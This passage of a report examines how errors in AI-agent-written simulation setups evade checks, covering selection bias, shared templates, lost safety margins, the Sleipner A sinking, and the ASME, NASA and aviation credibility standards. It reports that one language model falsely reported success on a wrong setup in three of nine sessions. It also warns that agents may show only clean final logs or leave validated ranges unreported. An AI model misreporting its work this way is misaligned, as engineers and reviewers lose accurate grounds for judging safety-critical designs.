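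Errors common to all candidates don't affect the choice. If three quarters of the variance in the 2% error is shared, the part that varies between designs has a standard deviation of 1%, and selecting among 100 designs adds about 2.5% to the error in the winner's estimate instead of 5%. The shared part remains in that estimate, but selection doesn't make it larger.

An optimiser, however, moves towards designs that score well rather than sampling at random, and these can include shapes that the setup represents badly. Starostina and colleagues measured this effect on a plate with a hole, an example supplied with the optimiser Tosca. Tosca's best design had a peak stress of 95.5 MPa on its own coarse mesh and 109.4 MPa on a finer one. The figures differed because the optimiser had built a sharp step into the edge of the hole that the coarse mesh could not resolve. The coarse model also understated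 peak stress in designs by AI agents, by 4% to 10%. With a fatigue exponent of 5, a plate whose life was predicted from the 95.5 MPa figure would last about half as long as predicted.

On the stent, Tosca targeted the peak stress on the surfaces it could move and lowered it by 39%. Meanwhile, strain built up in neighbouring patches that it could not move, reaching up to about 2.7 times the strain at which the material data end. The setup holds stress constant beyond that point, so an optimiser guided by stress cannot detect any further increase in strain.

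How much selection matters depends on the size of the gain. When Starostina and colleagues rebuilt and remeshed a stent without altering the design, its score changed by at most 0.003. GPT-6 Astra's best design had improved the score by 0.052, so mesh variation explains very little of that gain. On a simpler problem with four dimensions, however, a conventional optimiser found a design that looked 4.8% better than the original but was only 0.4% better on a finer mesh.

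The effect can be much larger where the model has little data behind it. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a model is accurate overall but wrong in a small, sparsely sampled region. The optimum lies in that region, and none of the promised performance there is real. The example is stylised, but *WingBench* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem with aircraft wings. Its flow simulation could mesh 999 of 1,000 wings from the original data. When optimisers and AI agents proposed the wings, meshing failed in about 41% of 6,629 requests, and the fast learned model often rated such wings highly. Those failures were visible, but the error would be hidden if an unusual wing meshed badly and still returned a score.

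A wrong setup can also make the score wrong for every candidate design. Starostina and colleagues asked language models to write a complete design study for a metal bar that should strain as little as possible when pulled. In three of nine sessions, Qwen 3.5 accepted a setup that ran but measured the wrong thing, and reported success. The mistakes were an elastic material in place of a plastic one, a pulling force of zero, and no strain registered. A setup that registers no strain gives every shape a perfect score, because the goal is to minimise strain.

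Re-evaluating the winning design removes the selection bias only if the new evaluation has an independent error. Rerunning the same input file gives the same result with the same error, while a new mesh or another solver replaces part of the error with a new one. Smith and Winkler propose a statistical correction that pulls each estimate towards what the designer expected beforehand, and pulls noisier estimates further. Ben-Haim objects that someone has to supply the probabilities for this correction, and that they may be guesswork for a new kind of design.

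### Reuse and common-cause errors

Companies reuse setups because it saves work and a well-tested template contains fewer errors than a new file. But an error in the template enters every part that uses it, and engineers call the resulting failures common-cause failures.

Suppose one setup in twenty contains a serious error, and a machine has twenty brackets. If engineers prepare each setup separately, one bracket will be wrong on average, and its result may look odd beside the other nineteen. If all twenty setups come from the same template, there is a 95% chance that none is wrong and a 5% chance that they all are. The average number of wrong brackets is the same, but comparing their results won't reveal an error they all share.

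Shared errors also defeat redundancy. Suppose two brackets hold the electronics box, each designed to carry it alone, and each bracket's simulation setup has a 5% chance of being wrong. The chance that both setups are wrong is 1 in 400 (0.05 × 0.05) if they are independent, but 1 in 20 if the brackets share one setup.

Agents can create the same dependence without copying a file, as happened when all nine attempts at one factory task doubled the demand. Shared software also creates it. In the system by Luo and colleagues, one piece of code connects the agents to the finite element solver for all five types of structure. Luo and colleagues point out that an error in this code would invalidate every later conclusion, and they test the code on ten standard cases, mostly simple beams and trusses. Two of the cases are frames, with one and two storeys, but the agents design frames of up to four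 storeys.

The error also carries over into later work. A load case from one product becomes the starting point for the next, and if a surrogate model is trained on the runs, its predictions agree with the faulty template.

Correcting the original does not correct the copies. Smith and Winkler published their correction in February 2007, but Ben-Haim's lecture notes, dated December 2019, still reproduce the uncorrected figures. A company that finds an error in a template therefore needs a list of every part, model and data set that used the template. The list also shows where one thorough check would protect the most products.

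### Removal of later barriers

A simulation error normally has to pass several other barriers before it reaches a customer, each of which is good at stopping certain errors but lets others through.

| Barrier | Can stop | Cannot stop |
|---|---|---|
| Hand calculation | Wrong units, loads or materials that push the result far from a simple estimate | A local peak that the formula leaves out, an assumption that both calculations share, or an error at a place nobody checks |
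| Safety factor | An understated stress, up to the size of the factor | A larger error, or a type of failure that nobody calculated |
| Prototype test | Wrong physics, inputs or mesh, if the test loads the part as service will | A load that the test also leaves out, damage slower than the test, or variation between parts |

For the bracket, a hand calculation of the natural frequency would immediately reveal that the simulation mistakenly used the stiffness of steel. But if the calculation and the simulation both treat the flange as rigid, their results will agree closely and may both be wrong. The 4 mm plate would pass a test with a steady weight, although the real vibration would break it. A shaker test would find the problem if someone specified the right frequency.

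A safety factor of 1.5 on stress covers a true stress up to 1.5 times the calculated value, or an understatement of up to a third. The same factor covers much less stress error when it is applied to fatigue life. With a fatigue exponent of 5, a factor of 1.5 on life covers a true stress only about 8% above the calculated value, whereas a factor of 1.5 on stress is equivalent to a factor of 7.6 on life.

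Trust in the simulation can weaken these barriers. Suppose the bracket's allowable stress of 70 MPa comes from a fatigue strength of 105 MPa and a safety factor of 1.5. If the joint flexes and the actual stress is 82 MPa instead of the calculated 60 MPa, the stress exceeds the allowable value but the bracket survives. Now suppose the company lowers the safety factor to 1.2 because it trusts its simulations. The allowable stress becomes 87.5 MPa, and the designer removes material until the calculated stress is 85 MPa. The same proportional error now produces an actual stress of 116 MPa, and the bracket breaks.

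Automated design can reduce the safety margin even when no one changes the policy on margins. Luo and colleagues had agents revise their designs until they passed a finite element analysis and a building code check, then improve a score that includes economy. The share of designs that complied rose from 57% to 99%, and material use fell by about 6%. The lowest safety factor in each design fell, on average, from about 10.4 to 6.7. That is still generous, and the extra material was partly waste, but it had also protected against errors in the analysis that the agents relied on to remove it.

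Losing a barrier can let through more errors than expected. If a hand calculation, a safety factor and a prototype test each let through one harmful error in five, and they work independently, one error in 125 gets past all three. Dropping the test raises this to one in 25. If the hand calculation also takes its loads from the simulation, it may repeat the simulation's errors, and the figure could approach one in five.

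### The loss of Sleipner A

The best-documented case of this kind is the Sleipner A gas platform, whose concrete base sank in a fjord near Stavanger, Norway, on 23 August 1991, decades before AI agents. Norwegian Contractors had built the base for the state oil company Statoil and was lowering it in the water to prepare for attaching the deck when a wall cracked. Water rushed into one of the four hollow shafts faster than the pumps could remove it. *Resonating Cultures* (Wackers, 2004) reports that the 22 people on board escaped and the structure sank within 18 minutes. *Failure of an Offshore Platform* (Collins, Vecchio and colleagues, 2000) puts the cost of the structure at $180 million and the total loss at about $700 million.

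The base was 110 m high and consisted of 24 cylindrical cells. Where the cells met, they left 32 small triangular spaces, called tricells, which were open at the top and filled with seawater. The tricell walls therefore had to resist the water pressure, which was highest during this operation.

Designers had tried to make the walls thin, since every centimetre removed saved a great deal of concrete and weight. According to Wackers, they found that the tricell walls had become too long for their thickness. To shorten them, they filled the sharp corners of each tricell with a triangular element. The team considered this a smart solution, but it reduced the number of elements along the wall in the finite element mesh from six to four. Some of the elements were also skewed, by 13 and 26 degrees. According to the team's handbook for the solver, NASTRAN, results were generally good up to 45 degrees.

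The mesh led to an underestimate of the shear force, which acts across the thickness of the wall and is highest near its ends. The underestimate was about 43% according to Wackers, and 47% according to an extract from a report by the research institute SINTEF. The true shear was therefore 1.75 to 1.9 times the calculated value, more than a safety factor of 1.5 could have covered. Collins and colleagues found that the design rules also overestimated the strength of the wall, because they overestimated how much the compression in it added to that strength. By those rules, the wall should have failed under 120 m of water, but it failed under about 65 m. It had to withstand 70 m safely, or 105 m with a factor of 1.5.

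Software compared these calculated forces with the strength of the concrete to show where the wall needed steel reinforcement. Stirrups, the bars that tie the two faces of a wall together, stopped just below the place where the wall broke. Straight bars about a metre long, with T-shaped ends, crossed the corner of the tricell, and the crack ran around their ends. Collins and colleagues calculated that the wall could have resisted about 20 m more water if the stirrups had continued upwards or the bars had been half a metre longer. That would have been enough for the operation, but not for the full safety factor.

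Reviewers had several chances to find the error. Engineers made manual checks, but at locations the software had selected as critical. Because the software understated the shear and overstated the strength, it never listed the ends of the tricell walls. Statoil had reduced the hours its own staff spent on review, and the outside reviewer, Veritec, saw only selected documents. Veritec expressed concern about long, narrow elements. The team then examined the irregular elements and proposed changes to some, but left those in the tricells as they were. One precedent for this was Gullfaks C, an earlier platform whose approved model had similar elements in a different part of the structure.

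Because the engineers trusted the analysis, they also left out safeguards that did not depend on finding the error. They discussed placing a minimum amount of steel at every level of the wall, regardless of the calculated requirement, but rejected the idea because it would add cost and weight and because they trusted the software. Earlier platforms had closed tricells with pipes that controlled the water inside. Sleipner A had an open hole instead, so nothing could stop the flow once the wall cracked.

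Wackers, who is not an engineer, accepts the technical findings but argues that there was no error at the time, only a series of reasonable improvements that passed every check. Collins and colleagues, two of whom had investigated the failure for the firm that designed the reinforcement, argue that simple hand calculations can always provide most of the important quantities and that engineers should always make them. The two accounts are compatible in practice. A hand calculation of the shear at the end of the tricell wall could have exposed the problem, but the engineers followed a procedure that had them check other places. A person therefore has to choose where to check rather than leave that choice to the simulation.

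Finding the flaws in the software would have taken too long, so the engineers designed the replacement by hand, using pre-computer methods. The new base received its deck in April 1993. Norwegian Contractors' own inquiry also blamed the finite element analysis, and full-scale tests of eight sections confirmed the cause, according to *The Sleipner sinking and Draugen* (2018). NAFEMS (2016) turned the tricell into an exercise in which analysts refine the mesh to improve the solution.

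### What incident reports would have to record

Researchers found the AI errors described so far in studies, where they could compare the result with a reference model, a known answer or a better simulation. Ordinary failure reports are poorly suited to showing whether such errors have damaged products in service. A report may give only the physical cause, such as a fatigue crack at a fillet, and would then read the same whether a person or an agent had entered the wrong stiffness.

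The details of even a major failure can stay out of public view for years. Statoil attributed the Sleipner loss to design errors within two months, as Oil & Gas Journal's *Statoil Cites Design Errors in Sleipner Structure Loss* (1991) reported. But Norway held no public inquiry, because the loss caused no deaths or environmental damage, and SINTEF's technical reports remained confidential until the parties settled their liability dispute in 1997.

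To connect a failure with AI-generated analysis, investigators would need the original input files, the request, and a record of which parts an agent wrote, which model it used, and which template it started from. They could then correct the suspected error and run both versions. If only the corrected version predicts the failure, the setup error probably contributed to it. The investigators' report should also name the checks that the original result passed and any other products analyzed with the same template.

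Near misses would be more common and perhaps more informative. An engineer who finds a wrong load before production, or a prototype that breaks when the simulation predicted it would hold, exposes the same kind of error with much less harm. Companies would also have to report how many analyses they ran, since ten errors in 100 analyses and ten in 100,000 call for different responses. A fair comparison with people would need the same records for setups that engineers wrote themselves.

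## Grade the decision and choose the technical standards

The evidence an engineer needs to accept or reject a simulation result depends on how heavily the decision relies on the simulation and how much harm a wrong decision would do. A wrong stress value leads to some redesign if a prototype test catches it, but can injure someone if nobody tests the part. Two published methods combine these two factors to grade the decision.

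### The VVUQ 40 procedure

ASME's *Assessing Credibility of Computational Modeling Through Verification and Validation* (2018) is the standard now known as VVUQ 40. Its scope is physics-based models of medical devices, but the procedure doesn't depend on medicine. In its March 2026 portfolio of standards, ASME also recommends it for the car industry and advanced manufacturing. The engineer takes six steps:

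1. State the question of interest, which is the specific decision or concern that the simulation helps to settle.
2. Write the context of use: what the model will predict, for which designs and conditions, and what other evidence will support the decision.
3. Rate the model influence, meaning the weight of the simulation relative to all the other evidence.
4. Rate the consequence of a wrong decision.
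5. Combine the two ratings into a model risk.
6. Set credibility goals, which fix how thorough the verification, validation and uncertainty quantification must be, and how closely the validation tests must resemble the intended use.

The engineer then gathers the evidence, compares it with the goals and documents the outcome. If the evidence falls short, the team can collect more or narrow the context of use, for example by adding a physical test.

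The second step is the easiest to do badly. "Stress analysis of the bracket" is not a context of use, because a reviewer can't tell from it whether anyone will test the part. The sixth step needs the most judgement. VVUQ 40 has no table for converting a medium risk into a mesh size or a number of tests, and ASME describes it as a framework for making assessments "using sound engineering judgment".

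Model risk doesn't depend on how likely the setup is to be wrong, so for the same decision, a setup written by an agent carries the same model risk as one written by an engineer with twenty years' experience. The credibility goals have to reflect the difference in how likely the two are to be wrong. VVUQ 40 allows for this by including use error, a mistake by whoever sets up or reads the model, among the errors that verification has to control. In the factory study by Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira, about one finished model in eight was wrong, so when an agent writes the setup, much of the verification effort should go to use error.

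ASME (2026) has published a worked example, VVUQ 40.1, about the tibial tray, the part of an artificial knee that sits on the shin bone. The manufacturer uses a model to simulate a standard fatigue test and find the worst-case size of tray. The manufacturer still physically tests that size, but if the simulation is wrong, a weaker size might reach patients without being tested.

### The bracket graded twice

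The aluminium bracket can serve as an example of both a less demanding decision than the tibial tray's and a more demanding one. The ratings below are illustrative.

| Step | Early concept choice | Replacement for a fatigue test |
|---|---|---|
| Question of interest | Which of three fillet shapes should go forward to detailed design? | Will the bracket outlast the machine, so that the company can release it without a fatigue test? |
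| Context of use | An agent-run analysis ranks the shapes by stress amplitude at the fillet, at 3 g and 25 Hz. The winner later gets a full analysis and a shaker test. | An agent-run analysis predicts the stress amplitude at the fillet, and an engineer compares it with the allowable 70 MPa. Nobody runs a bracket to failure. |
| Model influence | High, with only a hand calculation in support | High, with only a hand calculation in support |
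| Consequence of a wrong decision | Low: some days of redesign | High: the box could fall on an operator |
| Model risk | Low to medium | High |
| Main credibility goal | The gap between the shapes is larger than the error in that gap | The total error in the stress is below 10 MPa, with measurements to support this |

The simulation's influence on the concept study is high, even though a test follows, because the company makes the choice before the test and relies almost entirely on the simulation. The later shaker test lowers the consequence of a wrong choice. If the company drops that test to save time, the grade no longer holds, so the context of use should name the test as a condition.

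Suppose the analyses give stresses of 60, 66 and 75 MPa for the three fillets. All three share the load, the material, the joint and the meshing rules, so most errors cancel in the comparison. The engineer checks the setup against the request once, refines the mesh on the best two shapes and accepts the ranking if the 6 MPa gap remains. This takes perhaps an hour and requires no new measurements.

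Replacing the fatigue test is much harder. The calculated 60 MPa leaves 10 MPa below the allowable stress, and the engineer shouldn't use up the safety factor behind that allowable, since it becomes one of the few remaining barriers once the test is gone. The bolted joint alone can consume more than 10 MPa. If f is the real natural frequency in hertz, the stress at the fillet is

σ = 42.4 / (1 − (25/f)²) MPa,

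where 42.4 MPa is the stress that a steady 3 g load would cause. The stress stays below 70 MPa only if f is above about 40 Hz, compared with 46 Hz for a rigid flange. If the engineer reserves 4 MPa for all other errors, f has to be above about 42 Hz.

An engineer can measure that frequency quickly by bolting up a real bracket with its box and tapping it with an instrumented hammer. Refining the mesh cannot establish it. The test replaces the vague goal of a credible joint model with a measurement that the bracket passes or fails.

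The other goals for this context of use are also demanding. The team needs to mount several brackets on a shaker, with the same bolts and tightening torque as in service, and measure the strain near the fillet. VVUQ 40 calls such data the comparator, and the engineer has to judge whether its samples and conditions match the context of use. Data from another bracket on a stiffer mount would be weak evidence about this joint. The team also can't validate the model with data already used to tune it.

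By this point the company has paid for much of a test programme and avoided only the long run to failure, which takes a little under five days on the shaker for ten million cycles at 25 Hz. For one cheap bracket, the fatigue test may cost less than the evidence needed to skip it. That evidence is more likely to be worth its cost for a large casting, or for a family of fifty brackets that share one joint.

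### NASA's criticality matrix

NASA grades the same two things on five-point scales and combines them in a matrix.

| Influence of the simulation | I: Negligible consequence | II: Minor | III: Moderate | IV: Significant | V: Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5: Controlling | Green | Yellow | Red | Red | Red |
| 4: Significant | Green | Yellow | Yellow | Red | Red |
| 3: Moderate | Green | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow | Red |
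| 2: Minor | Green | Green | Green | Yellow | Yellow |
| 1: Negligible | Green | Green | Green | Green | Yellow |

Red decisions are clear candidates for the full standard, which has 43 requirements. For yellow decisions, the project's managers and NASA's technical authority decide how much of the standard to follow. For green decisions, there is no pressing need to follow it.

NASA defines the levels concretely enough for two engineers to agree on most cases. A minor injury is a moderate consequence, a severe injury is significant, and permanent disability or death is catastrophic. The simulation's influence is controlling when it is the only information available, and significant when another credible model or ample test data from similar systems supports it. Projects may adjust the definitions and set their own thresholds for cost and delay.

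The concept choice for the bracket has influence 4 and consequence II, which makes it yellow. Replacing the fatigue test with simulation is red because a falling box could cause a severe injury. If the box could only stop the machine until someone repaired it, the consequence would be III. Relying on the simulation alone would still be red, but adding a hand calculation as a second credible model would make the decision yellow. That rating is lenient when both calculations assume a rigid flange. Measurements are a sounder way to lower the influence. Some test information from the real bracket lowers it to 2, which makes the decision yellow even if the consequence is a severe injury.

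### Rating the evidence from 0 to 4

The matrix shows how much evidence a decision deserves. NASA then rates the evidence itself on 11 separate factors, each from 0 (insufficient evidence) to 4. Five concern the capability of the model before anyone uses it:

- the pedigree of the data behind it
- verification
- validation
- technical review of its development
- management of its development

The other six concern a particular result:

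- how well the proposed use fits the permitted uses
- the pedigree of the inputs
- uncertainty
- robustness, meaning how well the team knows which inputs the result is sensitive to
- technical review of the analysis
- management of the analysis

Three of these factors matter most for the bracket.

| Level | Validation | Input pedigree | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | All outputs agree with the real system over its full range of operation | All inputs trace back to the real system, with acceptable accuracy | Statistical analysis of the output, with all known sources carried through |
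| 3 | Key outputs agree with the real system in a representative environment | All inputs trace back to a sufficiently representative source, and the significant ones are accurate enough | A numerical estimate, with all known sources carried through |
| 2 | Key outputs agree with a sufficiently similar system | Some inputs have a formal source and an estimated uncertainty | Numerical estimates for most sources |
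| 1 | The concept of the model suits the problem | Some inputs have an informal source | A list of sources, judged in words |
| 0 | Insufficient evidence | Insufficient evidence | Insufficient evidence |

An analysis reaches a level only if it meets every condition for that level. If the agent guessed the joint's stiffness, the input pedigree can't rise above 2, however well documented the other inputs are. Without measurements, validation stays at 1. NASA warns against combining the factors or comparing one with another, so a company shouldn't average them or let a 4 for verification make up for a 1 for validation.

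The rating for permitted use is higher the more closely the new use resembles earlier ones, and a model gets at most 1 on its first use. An agent that writes a new setup for every request therefore scores near the bottom of the scale each time. A template that the company has validated for nearly identical brackets can reach 4, although an error in it would affect all of those brackets.

NASA also describes a simple check for human mistakes as part of verification. The software writes every input to a log, including choices made with a mouse, and someone compares the log with the intended inputs. This fidelity check works just as well on an agent's setup if the list of intended inputs comes from the request and not from the agent.

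### What NASA's 2026 handbook asks of AI

NASA (2026) approved a new edition of the handbook to this standard, NASA-HDBK-7009B, on 3 February. About two of its 175 pages concern AI models. They describe three roles for AI: it can be the model, it can produce inputs for a model, or it can automate an activity in the model's life cycle. As guidance, the handbook mostly recommends instead of requiring. It asks for the following:

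- In all three roles, the credibility assessment needs to address how the use of AI could affect the result.
- The team should characterise the risk of using AI and communicate it to practitioners, users, technical reviewers and decision-makers.
- If AI analyses the output of a simulation, the team should evaluate its possible effects on credibility.
- For an AI model that makes predictions, the team should understand and communicate the origin of the training data, the assumptions, and the decisions made in building and training it. The team should also test it on data independent of the training data.
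- As far as applicable, the evidence should show that there are enough training data to fit every parameter with the necessary confidence, and that the data include abnormal conditions as well as normal ones. It should also show that someone has looked for coincidental patterns, and has checked whether the data are too clean to prepare the model for noisy inputs.
- For a neural network, the evidence should show that its structure can capture the range and distribution of the real system's responses without being so complex that it picks up accidental patterns.

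The requests about training apply to surrogates. Elsewhere in the handbook, NASA states that a surrogate has all the assumptions and limitations of the simulation it was built from, plus its own. A machine-learned surrogate that a critical decision depends on is subject to the same credibility and risk evaluations as any other model.

They fit an agent poorly. An agent that writes the bracket's setup produces inputs and automates an activity, so the general requests apply to it. But an engineering company can't show that a commercial language model had enough training data to fit every parameter. NASA acknowledges that even "open" models often come without their training data, which can make evaluation difficult or impossible.

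It is also unclear whether the standard covers simulation agents. According to NASA, it should apply in most cases where AI plays a significant role in predicting how the real system responds. It applies less to chatbots, note-takers and similar generative tools that only support the work, and generative AI tools are mostly outside the handbook's scope, according to a data confidentiality warning worded "as of 2024". A simulation agent is a generative tool, but its choice of joint stiffness can change the predicted stress by a third. The first criterion is the better guide here because it depends on how the AI affects the result. By that criterion, the standard applies to the agent's work, but the handbook does not specify what evidence would show that an agent writes good setups.

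### Standards for the technical work

VVUQ 40 and NASA's standard help an engineer decide how much evidence to collect, but not how to refine a mesh or run a validation test. For that, engineers need a standard for their own discipline. The one for the bracket is VVUQ 10, ASME's *Standard for Verification and Validation in Computational Solid Mechanics* (2019, reaffirmed 2025). VVUQ 20 covers flow and heat transfer. Two newer ASME guides are less specific to a discipline. VVUQ 50.1 covers a model's life cycle, and VVUQ 60.1 is titled *Considerations and Questionnaire for Selecting Computational Physics Simulation Software* (2025). All of these documents are voluntary unless a contract, a regulator or a company rule makes them binding.

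| Document | What it provides | What it leaves to others |
|---|---|---|
| VVUQ 1 | Shared definitions | Any procedure |
| VVUQ 10 | A common language, a framework and general guidance for solid mechanics | The accuracy that a particular decision needs |
| VVUQ 20 | A way to calculate accuracy for one variable at one validation point | Accuracy under other conditions |
| VVUQ 50.1 | The stages of a model's life, from requirements through use and maintenance to retirement | How to verify and validate, beyond an outline |
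| VVUQ 60.1 | Questions to ask before choosing simulation software | Software that is not itself a simulator |

VVUQ 50.1 is useful for companies that let agents copy templates because it covers model maintenance and retirement, when someone has to know which products depend on a model. ASME describes VVUQ 60.1 as covering simulation software built on theory or on empirical data, which could include a surrogate sold as a simulator. It excludes non-simulation software, so an agent that only operates a solver appears to fall outside its scope.

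Aerospace engineers have more specific documents, such as ASTM's *Standard Practice for Structural Finite Element Model Verification and Validation* (2023), which already supports the certification of aircraft structures. It allows an engineer to update a validated model for a minor design change without full revalidation if the change is isolated and doesn't affect the model's overall behaviour. The bracket's thinner plate shows how easily someone could misjudge whether a change meets that condition.

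ASME's airframe standard, VVUQ 90, is still in development and did not appear in the March 2026 portfolio. *Vvuq 90 Credibility Assurance Framework for Aircraft Structures*, by the standard's chair, Torben Syberg of Boeing, describes a four-step process with a credibility assessment after each step. The amount of work depends on how critical the application is and how mature the simulation method is. Manufacturers would use the process to extend simulation beyond what regulators have accepted, possibly with less physical testing. They could also reuse evidence from an existing design for a similar one.

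A European draft standard for aerospace and defence, prEN 9247, *Verification and validation of numerical models and simulations* (2025), has a narrower scope. It applies to models based on physical equations, so it excludes surrogates trained purely on data. It does cover the conventional solver that an agent runs, and it includes a simulation plan template and an example criticality matrix. In April 2026, a standards catalogue listed it as unpublished, with a publication date of 11 November 2026. Anyone citing it should check whether a final text has replaced the draft.

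DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships and energy equipment, covers the subject in several documents. *Assurance of simulation models* (2021) uses the risk of the application to set a required level of confidence, then examines both the supplier and the model. DNV-RP-0665 covers machine-learning applications, and GlobalSpec lists its scope as processes for assuring that an application is trustworthy throughout its life cycle. DNV's *Taking AI from hype to real value* describes the aim as keeping an application aligned with its intended purpose and within acceptable risk. *Assurance of AI-enabled systems* (2023) covers whole systems that contain AI. An agent running a finite element solver involves all three subjects, so a company that follows DNV would have to combine the documents itself.

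### VVUQ 70 and the gap around agents

As of spring 2026, ASME's subcommittee on machine learning, VVUQ 70, had not published a standard, although engineers sometimes mention VVUQ 70 as if it were one. ASME's overview page, *Verification, Validation and Uncertainty Quantification (VVUQ)*, lists the subcommittee but no published document from it, and the March 2026 portfolio doesn't include VVUQ 70 either. The subcommittee was still active and was due to meet at Vanderbilt University in May, according to the programme for ASME's annual symposium (ASME, 2026).

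The subcommittee's chair, Joshua Kaizer of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, reported in *Credibility Assessment Framework for Machine Learned Models, Revisited* (2025) that the subcommittee had shifted its priorities towards a framework for judging the credibility of machine-learned models. Kaizer's own proposal covers models that predict physical values. It sets out axioms that must hold for any credible model, and the assessor checks whether each can reasonably be shown to be true. It treats a physics-based model as a special case of a data-driven model, in which the engineer has knowledge beyond the data.

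Kaizer starts from axioms because most existing frameworks rely on past experience and expert judgement, and may miss errors that nobody has met before. That concern applies to agents too, since they can make mistakes that a trained analyst rarely would, such as leaving the obstacle out of a flow simulation. But an agent doesn't predict a physical value itself, so a standard like the one Kaizer proposes would help engineers judge surrogates but would largely not cover agent-written setups. Practice is behind even for surrogates, since *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning* (Jakeman, Barba and colleagues, 2025) concludes that good modelling practice has lagged behind the use of machine learning in science.

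No standard described here specifically addresses a setup written by an agent. NASA's handbook comes closest, as it calls in general terms for assessing AI that produces inputs or automates a step. The gap is smaller in practice than it sounds, because most requirements apply to the setup and the result regardless of who produced them. An engineer can check whether the bracket's joint stiffness traces to a measurement without knowing whether a person or an agent entered it.

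Three parts of NASA's approach assume a human analyst. First, reports to decision-makers include the qualifications of the people who developed and used the model, and an agent has none in this sense. Second, NASA defines peer review as assessment by people of equal technical standing to those responsible for the work. The company therefore has to name a responsible person before it can choose a reviewer, and a second agent doesn't count as a peer. Third, reports include execution warnings and errors. An agent that repairs its own failures may hand over only the clean log of its last run, so the engineer should ask for the logs of every attempt.

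The context of use is a good place to fill the gap. For the bracket, it could include one more sentence recording what the agent did in the setup, in enough detail for a failure investigation. The credibility goals could then require someone to trace every value the agent chose by itself. Evidence about the agent's general performance belongs separately, under tool qualification.

AI may also help with the assessment. According to ASME, researchers from NASA's Glenn Research Center were to present work at the May symposium that uses language models to assess the credibility of simulations and their adherence to NASA's standards. A language model could plausibly find a missing uncertainty estimate in a long report, but recognising that a documented input is the wrong one is harder.

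### Does compliance make a prediction reliable?

Barna Szabó, of the simulation software firm ESRD, objects that these standards grade a model's credibility rather than its reliability. Szabó uses "credibility" to mean evidence that a team followed a suitable process of verification, validation and uncertainty quantification, and "reliability" to mean how accurately the model predicts a particular quantity of interest. A model can comply fully with the ASME and NASA standards without having an error estimate for the decision. In one of Szabó's examples, an engineer has to report a spacecraft's margins of safety to within 3%. A chart of 0 to 4 ratings can't show whether the margins are that accurate.

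Szabó wants engineers to estimate the numerical error from a series of increasingly refined solutions. He also wants them to use a model only within its domain of calibration, the range of conditions for which its assumptions hold and test data support its parameters. The quantity being computed must have a finite exact value, so a model used to find the maximum stress can't contain sharp corners or point supports. That rule would have excluded the peak stress in Wilke's L-bracket.

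The argument could benefit ESRD commercially. Szabó writes on the firm's website that developers of older finite element programs did not design them with reliability in mind, and urges companies to make software suppliers prove that they meet technical criteria. But the objection doesn't depend on who makes it. The bracket analysis could earn respectable ratings on most of NASA's factors, and a manager still wouldn't know from them whether the 60 MPa stress figure is accurate to within 2 MPa or 20 MPa.

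The standards do require numbers, at least at the higher levels. For a score of 3 in verification, NASA requires all important errors to satisfy limits that the project has specified. A 3 in uncertainty requires a numerical estimate, and validation requires criteria for what counts as agreement. VVUQ 20 produces an accuracy figure for a named variable. The project has to supply the limits, since no standards committee can know that this bracket has 10 MPa to spare. Szabó is right about teams that set loose limits, because they can comply and learn very little.

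Szabó's conditions don't protect against every setup error either. An analysis could meet all of them and still use the stiffness of steel for the aluminium bracket. An engineer would find the mistake by tracing the material back to the drawing, the kind of process evidence that the standards grade.

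## Find out what regulators and liability law require

Standards such as VVUQ 40 describe good evidence, but the law determines whether a company may skip a test and who pays if the part fails. Both depend on the product. An aircraft manufacturer has to convince an aviation authority before the aircraft enters service. The maker of an ordinary factory machine assesses it in-house and may have to defend the analysis only after an accident.

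Regulators' documents also differ in how binding they are. Companies must follow a regulation. Guidance describes a way to comply that the regulator normally accepts, though a company may propose another. A draft has no force, but it shows what the regulator's staff are likely to ask.

### Aircraft structures

In the US, section 25.307 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations (14 CFR 25.307) requires manufacturers of large aeroplanes to show that the structure is strong and stiff enough under every critical load. The current wording, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Proof of structure*, lets them rely on analysis only if the structure is of a kind for which "experience has shown this method to be reliable". Otherwise they have to test. *AC 25.307-1*, guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), traces this principle back to the early 1940s.

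The rule ties a method's reliability to a kind of structure. Twenty years of good predictions for riveted aluminium frames do not count as experience with bonded composite joints, even if the company uses the same solver for both. To judge reliability, engineers compare the new structure with tested ones and check how accurate or conservative the method was for those.

The wording leaves open whether the "method" includes whoever writes the setup. On a narrow reading, the method is finite element analysis, and an agent is just a new user of it. On a broad reading, the company's good record belongs to its analysts and their procedures, so an agent that chooses joints, loads and elements differently is a new method without a record. Planning for the broad reading is safer because silent errors mostly arise in the setup, not the solver.

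Related rules cover load inputs and fatigue. EASA's *CS 25.301 Loads*, a European specification, requires the manufacturer to validate its load calculation methods with in-flight load measurements, unless it can show that the methods are reliable. An accurate stress analysis therefore doesn't help if the agent took its loads from an unproven source. For large helicopters, eCFR's *Proof of structure* explicitly applies the same condition to both static and fatigue analysis. A separate fatigue rule for large aeroplanes requires analysis supported by test evidence.

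The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) publishes specifications that are not legally binding by themselves. *CS25 Airworthiness Code* (Bentley, 2021) explains that they form the starting point for a "certification basis" defined for each product. The agency's most detailed document on simulation is *Modelling & Simulation* (2020), a proposed certification memorandum for the structures of large aeroplanes. It was still a draft in December 2025, when EASA's *Overview of planned, under development, and final Certification Memoranda* listed it as under review after public comments. Even a final memorandum would not be binding.

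Under the draft, EASA would look more closely when a company plans to rely more on simulation than before, reduce testing, extrapolate beyond accepted results or use a technique that is new to the company. Established mixtures of analysis and testing would not get this extra scrutiny. The agency would decide case by case, weighing how critical and complex the analysis is against the test data, the safety margins and the company's experience. The draft asks companies to address six items and seek agreement early. It predates simulation agents, so the last column of the table below is an interpretation.

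| Item | What the company documents | What an agent changes |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Evidence that the solver, the pre- and post-processors and the scripts work | The agent's own scripts count, and it may write new ones for every run |
| Validation | A strategy that names the test data and how to compare them with the analysis | The strategy has to cover every setup the agent will write, as well as the one that matches the test |
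| Errors and uncertainties | Their sources, and how the analysis accounts for them | Any value the agent guessed belongs on the list |
| Extrapolation and similarity | The range of conditions that the tests support, and reasons for going beyond it | The agent may leave that range without reporting it |
| Experience and expertise | Company procedures, and staff qualified to use the tool and interpret its results | A qualified person still has to understand the model |
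| Documentation and records | Models, inputs, results and software versions, kept so that someone can retrieve or recreate them | The company may be unable to rerun a language model that its vendor has withdrawn |

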